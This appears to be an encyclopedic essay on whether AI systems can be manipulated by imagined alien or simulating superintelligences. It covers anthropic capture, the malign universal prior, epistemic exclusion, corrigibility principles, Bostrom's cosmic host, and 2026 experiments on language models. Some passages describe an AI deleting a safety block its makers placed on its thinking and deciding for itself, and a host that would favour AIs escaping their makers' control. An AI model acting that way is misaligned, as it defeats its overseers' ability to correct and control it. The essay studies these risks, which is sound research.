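Intelligence also doesn't guarantee that an AI will outgrow the belief. Casper (2020) argues in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* that even a superintelligent system could keep a stable delusion if the delusion rarely or never hurts performance in ordinary situations. A belief about simulators that affects only one decision would fit that description.

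Yudkowsky replied that the belief may be true. If the AI falls for the attack only when it correctly predicts millions of copies, he would expect distant superintelligences to run millions, since simulating an AI that is not yet superintelligent takes them very little computation. Bluffing would take even less, but it fails against an AI with a good enough model of the bluffer. A safeguard that removes only false beliefs would then be useless, because the attacker can make the belief true.

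Christiano disputed the equal weighting behind this. He thought that a uniform prior over observers, which gives every copy the same weight as the original, was a critical failure of learning, and that calling the resulting beliefs "true" or "false" took too much philosophy for granted. AIXI does not weight observers equally, and it also considers predictors, some of them quite simple, that reject the simulation argument. If such a predictor starts with a weight of one in a thousand, the number of copies alone can't raise belief in the simulation above 99.9 per cent. Under equal weighting, by contrast, the probability of being the original is 1/(*N* + 1), which approaches zero as the number of copies grows. Christiano was willing to debate whether AIXI would settle at 50 per cent or 99.999 per cent, but he ruled out anything close to absolute certainty. This limits the damage in his weak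 regime, but it is less reassuring for a genie that needs only to find the simulation more likely than not.

A later proposal keeps the AI's probabilities but changes how the AI uses them. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* describes an honest Oracle that people consult about whether to fight a neighbouring alien civilization. They ask which decision their President will approve of in ten years. The Oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation that takes little compute and whose makers have values closer to the aliens', so it predicts that the President will approve of surrender. The post mostly blames the question. It argues that people care far more about getting the decision right in the real world, where large parts of the universe depend on it, so they should weigh each possibility by its stakes as well as its probability.

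This remedy exploits how few resources the attacker puts into each copy. In the invented numbers above, the AI gives the real world a weight of only 1 in 100,000, but the prize there is worth a trillion times the resources used to run a copy. Weighing by stakes, the AI should favour acting as if it were in the real world by about ten million to one. This reasoning doesn't apply to Matolcsi's offer, because he would give real planets in return.

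The remedy also assumes that the AI already knows what it values. A DWIM genie is still finding out what its programmers want, and it would get a different answer in each simulation, so it can't tell what is at stake until it knows whom it serves. Its designers could tell it to serve only unsimulated programmers, but they would need a definition of simulation precise enough for a machine to apply. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy uses the term "atheist prior" for a starting set of beliefs that rules out simulations, and warns that engineering one might be very difficult in practice.

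### Models that only predict

The DWIM genie was a hypothetical design, but *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) raises the same problem for systems that resemble language models. The paper treats such a model as a predictor of what certain "cameras" will show, where a camera is any process that turns the world into data, such as collecting text from the internet. Users steer the model by giving it an observation and having it predict what comes next.

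Hubinger and colleagues call the danger anthropic capture and describe two ways it can happen. The model may think from the start that its training data came from a simulation, perhaps because it expects a future malign superintelligence to run many simulations of it. Or a user may give it an observation so improbable, such as a very lucky result from a random number generator, that a simulation becomes the better explanation. In both cases the model may predict that the simulators are about to alter the simulated world, and they can then steer its output.

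This version doesn't require Yudkowsky's third condition. The model has no programmers to misidentify and doesn't need goals. People who rely on its predictions carry out the remaining steps.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that much depends on how the model represents its cameras. If it represents them as particular physical devices and processes, it has no reason to predict what simulated cameras would show. If it leaves open where its data comes from, simulated cameras are one possible source. More careful prompting doesn't solve this, since anything a user describes could also happen in a simulation. A model might never represent the simulation hypothesis, because doing so doesn't help it in training, but a model that has learned a very general method of searching for explanations would find it anyway. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that confidence would probably require tools for inspecting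 the model's internal reasoning. They support these claims with argument rather than an experiment on a captured model.

The theoretical dispute has since centred on the universal prior, the rule by which AIXI favours shorter programs. In a 2016 blog post, Christiano argued that this prior might be open to manipulation. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* summarises the argument that many short programs describe universes containing agents with preferences, and that these agents will try to influence the prior and succeed. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that no computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, so beings inside those programs could not, strictly speaking, use it or simulate anyone who did.

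*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but says that many conditions must hold for it to work. The attackers' universe must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly quickly, and that life must have plenty of computing power and a strong desire to influence other universes. The post guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". The Oracle post also concedes that the problem is unlikely to have practical consequences any time soon.

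### A hostile mind inside the AI

Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that the rule against having hostile superintelligences anywhere near us should also cover ones simulated inside the AI. Christiano had three objections. First, he wrote that the worry matters only if AI development on Earth is so slow that letting an AI speculate about aliens is by far the most effective way to get a powerful AI, and he thought such slow development was a dead end for other reasons. Second, he argued that an AI with so much computing power would surely be thinking about how to think, so the outcome would depend on whether it judges its own robustness correctly, which designers have to get right in any case. His third objection was about crazy-sounding concerns and the burden of proof.

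Yudkowsky's answer, the genie that comes to contain a smaller but unrestrained mind, deals with the first objection because the genie already has the computing power, so nobody has to choose speculation about aliens as a route to it. The answer is less effective against the second, since a genie that knew its own weaknesses would decline to run a hostile mind that it couldn't contain. Yudkowsky doesn't explain why a genie powerful enough to model such a mind might still misjudge the risk, although a system whose designers have deliberately limited its thinking might well have blind spots about itself.

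He also leaves open how the inner mind would get out. Hubinger and colleagues describe a simple way, using a future AI on Earth instead of an alien. Suppose a user asks a predictive model for a complete solution to the alignment problem, dated a year from now. Humans are unlikely to produce one so soon. The model may predict that the most likely author is a deceptive superintelligence that published the "solution" to manipulate its readers, and then write what such an author would write. The user asked for the text and will read it, so nothing has to break out of the model.

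A model can imitate a malign superintelligence without being superintelligent, and its training data need not contain any examples of one. Hubinger and colleagues compare the model to a human researcher who tries hard to do exactly what a malign superintelligence would do. They say it would be unwise to trust that person, and that hundreds of such people could endanger everyone. They expect the problem to grow as AIs improve, because good work will be stronger evidence that an AI produced it. An exceptionally strong game of chess probably came from very good human players in 1990, but almost certainly came from a computer by 2022.

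Hubinger and colleagues also give a small example from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. It wrote a bland article about the future of AI and attributed it in the byline to "an AI writer". They caution that OpenAI's later training of the model may have made this more likely. The example shows at most that a model can guess that a machine wrote the text, not that it would imitate a hostile one.

### Mindcrime

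Mindcrime can happen without an attacker or an unusual decision theory. An AI that models an alien civilization closely may create conscious beings, subject them to whatever suffering its theory predicts, and delete them when it has its answer. The harm is done even if the AI never acts on the result. The risk depends on how detailed the model is, since an AI that only estimates how many civilizations exist creates no conscious beings.

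The same concern applies to the simulations that people have proposed as a defence. Nelson acknowledged in the 2012 list that a future society's ethical rules about creating intelligence might forbid such simulations. For ethical reasons, Matolcsi might not switch off even the simulated AIs that fail his test, and he would forbid the ones that pass from using their ten planets to torture sentient beings.

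## Can an AI be designed not to think about aliens?

Every danger on Yudkowsky's list begins when the AI models a distant mind. If designers could prevent that, they would avoid all four dangers without having to settle which decision theory is right or which simulations can suffer. Arbital's remedy includes removing the AI's incentive to model aliens, because a capable AI that still has that incentive will look for a way around any exclusion.

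An AI's incentive to learn about aliens depends on what it already suspects. A genie that paints cars gains nothing by learning about them, because what it learned would not change how it paints. But if the genie suspects that aliens are simulating it, or might punish it, learning more could change everything it does. Its ignorance about aliens is therefore fairly stable until it has this suspicion, and very unstable afterwards.

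An innocent task could lead an AI to think about aliens. If someone asks it how likely humanity is to survive the next thousand years, a good forecast would consider the Fermi paradox, since one explanation for it is that civilizations tend to destroy themselves. Another explanation is that alien civilizations exist but keep quiet, and the AI might then ask what they are doing.

### Epistemic exclusion

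When Yudkowsky described epistemic exclusions in December 2015, nobody had investigated how to build one that an AI would keep while modifying itself. The main obstacle is that most facts are linked to many others. He asks how anyone could make an AI that predicts everything in the world very well but neither knows nor wants to know what is in your basement.

Suppose that this AI also has to predict your electricity bill. Its predictions will be more accurate if it assumes that something under the house draws two kilowatts day and night. If it also predicts your shopping, it may notice that you buy a lot of fertilizer. It has then worked out that you are growing plants in the basement, even though it has no model labelled "basement". Yudkowsky expects many simple designs to fail this way, by producing something that isn't technically a model of the basement but functions as one.

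His other example is a first-rate mathematician who never knows or cares whether 333 is prime. Hiding that one fact would damage a good deal of ordinary arithmetic. A number is divisible by nine if its digits add up to a multiple of nine, a fact behind the old method of checking sums called casting out nines. The digits of 333 add up to nine, so it isn't prime, and the mathematician would have to avoid the method whenever 333 came up. Multiplying 3 by (100 + 10 + 1) would also be a problem, because it shows that 333 is 3 times 111.

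Yudkowsky concedes that a practical exclusion needn't be perfect. It would only have to keep the AI ignorant enough to serve the designers' particular reason for it. How much ignorance is enough depends on the danger. An AI limited to crude models of aliens would be fairly safe from blackmail and mindcrime, which both require detailed models. It would be less safe from probable environment hacking, which might require only a rough estimate of how many civilizations run simulations.

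### The behaviorist genie

The behaviorist genie would be designed not to model human minds as well as alien ones. It is named after the psychologists who avoided discussing what happens inside the mind. It could still be extremely good at understanding materials and machines. Arbital outlines two ways to build it.

One option is a cleanly designed AI that detects when a problem is turning into a problem about a mind and sends it to a special class of permitted models. The detector would have to catch every case, including models of things that people only partly affect, such as traffic, prices or the shape of a field. The permitted models would have to be too simple to be conscious. The designers might allow a better model of the programmers' intentions, but not one good enough to let the AI manipulate the programmers. If the AI could modify itself, it would also have to preserve these restrictions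 each time it did.

The alternative is an AI that runs a known algorithm and doesn't improve itself. Human monitors identify each new subject, and the AI may study it only if they approve. They don't need to define "alien" in terms a machine can apply, because they can just never approve the topic. Arbital suggests that this might mostly keep the AI from thinking about aliens, provided that it never gets around the list of approved subjects, even unintentionally. It would take a lot of human attention, though. If the AI tried to open a new area of human modelling every second, somebody would have to check each one.

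Today's language models fit neither design. Their developers don't approve subjects one at a time, but train the models on huge collections of text that include a lot of writing about aliens. The developers also don't fully understand the algorithms that the models learn.

Aliens may be easier to exclude than humans, and one reason Arbital gives is that no aliens are visible. People affect almost everything an AI on Earth observes, so an AI that couldn't model them would predict badly, but leaving out aliens should hardly affect its other predictions. The basement problem mostly disappears, because ordinary data such as electricity bills doesn't depend on what is happening in another galaxy.

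Excluding only aliens from an AI's thinking would also limit its usefulness less than behaviorism would. Arbital acknowledges that behaviorism is a very severe restriction, since an AI that can't understand minds can't do much to help people work out what they want it to do. An AI ignorant only of aliens could still help with that. But even without any visible aliens, an AI could still arrive at the subject through theory alone.

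### The principles of 2022

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in an online novel. In *Let’s See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022), he challenged readers to improve on a list of principles he was writing for the novel. Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. In the novel, a project in a civilization called dath ilan has worked out how to build a limited AI, in case it ever has to build one quickly.

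One of the principles, "behaviorism", forbids the AI to model other minds in accurate detail. The novel illustrates the danger with an AI that has to fill a cauldron and can lose unlimited points for side effects. The AI begins to suspect that hostile aliens built the box it is in. The aliens might make any answer it gives cause enormous side effects unless it words the answer to influence its operators the way they want. It might also reason that very few of its copies are in dath ilan, and stop considering the real operators at all. Several of the other principles should keep this attack from being lethal, but in the novel the better defence is not to model other minds.

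Unlike the Arbital article, the list also covers the case where the exclusion fails. It advises against giving the AI its operators' true utility function, even if somebody could write it down. A distant superintelligence could then blackmail the AI by threatening to bring about the outcomes that rank lowest under that function. An AI that cares only about a cauldron gives a blackmailer much less to threaten. An accidentally flipped sign would also turn an AI that maximizes what people value into one that minimizes it.

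The list also sets numerical limits. The AI's utilities run from 0 to 1, and it should not seriously consider probabilities below 0.0001 per cent. If something less likely than that still seems to matter, the AI should stop and report an error. With these bounds, a threat with a one-in-a-million chance of being real can reduce expected utility by at most a millionth, however terrible it is. The bounds don't help once the AI is almost certain that it is in a simulation, because the probability is then close to 1.

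The AI should also learn only what it needs for its task and, where possible, keep its thinking about different subjects separate. A genie that studied chemistry without connecting it to cosmology or decision theory would be less likely to start thinking about aliens by accident.

### Would the AI stay ignorant?

In a comment on Yudkowsky's page about probable environment hacking, Christiano wrote that if humans can imagine such scenarios, trying to prevent a sophisticated AI from considering them is "pretty futile". He was much more optimistic about straightforward strategies for preventing the harm.

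His argument is strong when applied to an AI with broad abilities. A handful of people worked out these ideas in their spare time, so a system that reasons better than they do about most subjects could probably do the same. The argument is weaker for a narrow system, since chess programs have been better than any human for decades without reasoning about aliens. The monitored AI with a known algorithm is an attempt to extend that narrowness to more useful work, but it is unclear whether it could remain narrow while doing anything important.

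Christiano also thought the behaviorist genie was too unlikely to deserve attention while there were more urgent problems. He would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety, and thought this would require a very well-coordinated world where all reasonable approaches to control had failed. That objection applies mainly to excluding human minds, since an AI that avoided thinking only about aliens would lose little usefulness. He also found it hard to imagine an AI that its makers could nearly control but that became dangerous when it started thinking about people, an objection that applies equally to aliens. He thought such a fault would suggest that something was deeply wrong and would probably cause trouble in some other way.

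In 2022 Christiano said that a list of corrigibility principles was at the wrong level of abstraction, and that it was better to ask what makes a system corrigible. In his example, a cleaner who breaks a valuable vase can tell the owner, make a clumsy attempt to hide the damage, or replace the vase and lie so well that the owner never finds out. The owner will rate honesty and perfect deception highly, but not the clumsy attempt between them. Christiano thought this gap made corrigibility a natural category that designers might aim for. An AI on the honest side of the gap would presumably report that it had begun to worry about alien simulators, and its operators could respond. That would be more like the alarms Yudkowsky also hoped for, which would sound when an AI began to imagine distant minds planning to hack it.

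The post *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that the AI itself would remove the exclusion. It describes a limited AI, slightly cleverer than its makers, that cares about humanity and reads Vernor Vinge's story *True Names*. In the story, hackers hunt an opponent whose delayed replies suggest he may be communicating from outside Earth. The AI realizes that it can't assume its own makers are who they seem to be either.

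While thinking about this, the AI notices a strange block whenever it tries to consider distant superintelligences in relation to its values. The block looks like a well-meant precaution by its makers, but it might also have been put there by aliens who had taken control of the AI and were posing as humanity. To rule this out, the AI removes the block, and from then on it decides for itself how to defend against such minds.

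The author admits that this is a single scenario and that there are obvious, valid objections to generalizing from it. One is that an AI with a working block could not suspect alien interference, because that suspicion is itself a thought about distant superintelligences, so the block in the story must already be failing. The AI also still wants to know about aliens, whereas Yudkowsky's definition calls for an AI that doesn't want to model the excluded subject. An AI without that desire would have much less reason to resist the block. But nobody knows how to remove the desire, so the story may fairly represent an exclusion that is only partly built.

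The scenario also depends on the AI's design. An AI that can't modify itself can't remove the block on thinking about aliens. One that wants only to produce two identical strawberries, and doesn't care who asked for them, has little reason to check whether its makers are genuine. Removing the block wouldn't settle whether they are. If aliens already control the AI, they may also control the reasoning that leads it to remove the block, and if they don't, removing it exposes the AI to them. Asking the programmers wouldn't settle it either, since the AI doubts that they are who they seem to be.

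A narrower version of the objection still holds. An AI that can examine its own workings may find a gap in its thinking and use it to guess what is missing. The author would prefer to align the AI's "logical immune system", its ability to think about hostile minds without giving in to them. A policy of refusing threats would be one part of this defence. An AI with such a defence would have no gap to discover and undo. But the author has no idea how to build it, so the title's claim that exclusion is harder compares two things that nobody can yet do.

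### The case for listening to them

Nick Bostrom recommends nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's policy. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), he argues that humanity should build a superintelligence that respects the preferences of whatever powers dominate the cosmos as a whole. He calls these powers the cosmic host, which might consist of galactic civilizations, simulators, superintelligences or gods. He thinks a host probably exists, because one would likely exist if the universe is infinite, if there is a multiverse, or if we live in a simulation.

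Bostrom describes how the host could influence what happens in our region even if it has no physical access to it. The host controls other places that somebody here cares about, and it can make events there depend on its model of how that person acts. A blackmailer in another galaxy would use the same mechanism. Bostrom says the host's influence would plausibly increase greatly if we built a superintelligence, which could work out what the host wants and do it. Yudkowsky fears that increase, while Bostrom treats it as a reason the host may want us to build one.

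He gives prudential and moral reasons for respecting the host's norms. The prudential reason is that our fate may depend on whether we follow them. One moral reason is that humanity is like a guest, who ought to follow the house rules even when they seem odd. Another is that beings who know far more than we do about nearly everything else may also know more about morality. He wants a superintelligence to be a "good cosmic citizen", cooperative and modest in its demands. Human values may suit this role, because most of us would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred.

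How good the advice is depends on what the host is like. Bostrom allows that its members might disagree too much to have any common norms. He also considers a host made up mostly of AIs that escaped their makers' control. If such AIs generally end up with the same goal, the host might prefer that ours escape too. A paperclip maximizer's demand could then be a cosmic norm, which a good cosmic citizen would help carry out.

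The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because Bostrom has a mature superintelligence in mind and Yudkowsky is worried about an early, limited one. People could first build an AI that ignores aliens, then leave dealings with the host to a later AI that they had good reason to trust. Bostrom sees some merit in keeping options open until we know more, but he also gives a reason not to postpone everything. Some prudential reasons for following norms may depend on not knowing one's own position, as when people agree on fair rules before learning who will be rich. A better-informed civilization might no longer have those reasons. The host may therefore care whether we are already working towards a successor that would respect its norms.

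### Tests on language models

A 2026 project, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, tested whether written instructions could move language models towards Bostrom's view. It used AI delegates representing six outlooks, including Kantian ethics, virtue ethics and the cosmic host, to draft constitutions, which are statements of principles for an AI to follow. The weight given to the cosmic host varied between versions. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, along with the open models Qwen 3, Kimi K2 and OLMo 3.1, then read a constitution and answered 30 moral dilemmas, each a choice between human welfare, reducing suffering and the host's preferences.

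Without a constitution, Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's side 18 per cent of the time, and no Claude Opus or GPT model tested did so more than 11 per cent of the time. A constitution that gave the host 90 per cent weight raised Gemini's figure to 35 per cent, but raised Claude Opus 4.6's by only three percentage points. GPT-5.1's figure fell slightly.

The result most relevant to Yudkowsky's remedy came from a constitution that didn't mention aliens or simulations and kept only abstract advice about choosing policies as if for many similar agents. Gemini 3 Pro's support for the host rose by 25 points with this version, more than with the one that openly discussed the host. A filter that searched a model's instructions for the word "alien" would have let this version through. The comparison is confounded, though, because the shorter constitution also dropped a strict rule about preventing severe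 suffering, which had turned some models against the host. Language models wrote the dilemmas, which often included aliens, and most results rest on three runs.

The author also had pairs of models discuss Bostrom's paper. When Gemini 3 Pro had the full text, it raised the possibility of coercion through threats to make simulated beings suffer, although the paper doesn't discuss blackmail. In a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.1, the copy told to be more sympathetic to the host had largely given up by the 24th turn. Some models can evidently discuss these ideas without accepting them, at least in conversation. But they still know the ideas, and a developer who wanted to prevent that would probably have to remove a great deal from their training text, including Yudkowsky's warning.

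Other experiments bear on his exemption for AIs that can't consider logical decision theories. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play a one-off prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar its decisions were to the other player's, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Without this information, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With it, six of the nine always defected at 0 per cent, reached full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent, then returned to defecting as the score rose further.

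The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated out of self-interest. At high similarity, up to 96 per cent of the reasoning samples included the argument that similar players will choose alike, so cooperating is better. Kundu and colleagues also cite an evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 in which Anthropic found that more capable models viewed evidential decision theory more favourably. Like logical decision theory, it can favour cooperating with a copy, so developers can't assume that more capable models will be unable to reason this way.

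Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also applied the argument where it had no basis, responding even to similarity scores that were random noise. These experiments involved no threats, and a player in the same game is much easier to reason about than a mind in another galaxy. But an AI that accepts a meaningless number as evidence of a link between two minds might also accept a poor argument for a link with a distant mind.

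Telling a model not to think about aliens would be the simplest form of exclusion, but it is unlikely to be enough. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) compared models' internal states when a prompt mentioned a concept, when it included instructions to suppress the concept, and when the concept was absent. The concept was easiest to recover from those states after a plain mention. It was harder to recover after an instruction to suppress it, but still far easier than when the concept was absent. A recoverable trace doesn't prove that a model is reasoning about the concept. Designers could also use the trace, since a monitor that detects it could sound an alarm or send the problem to a simpler model, as the self-monitoring behaviorist genie would.
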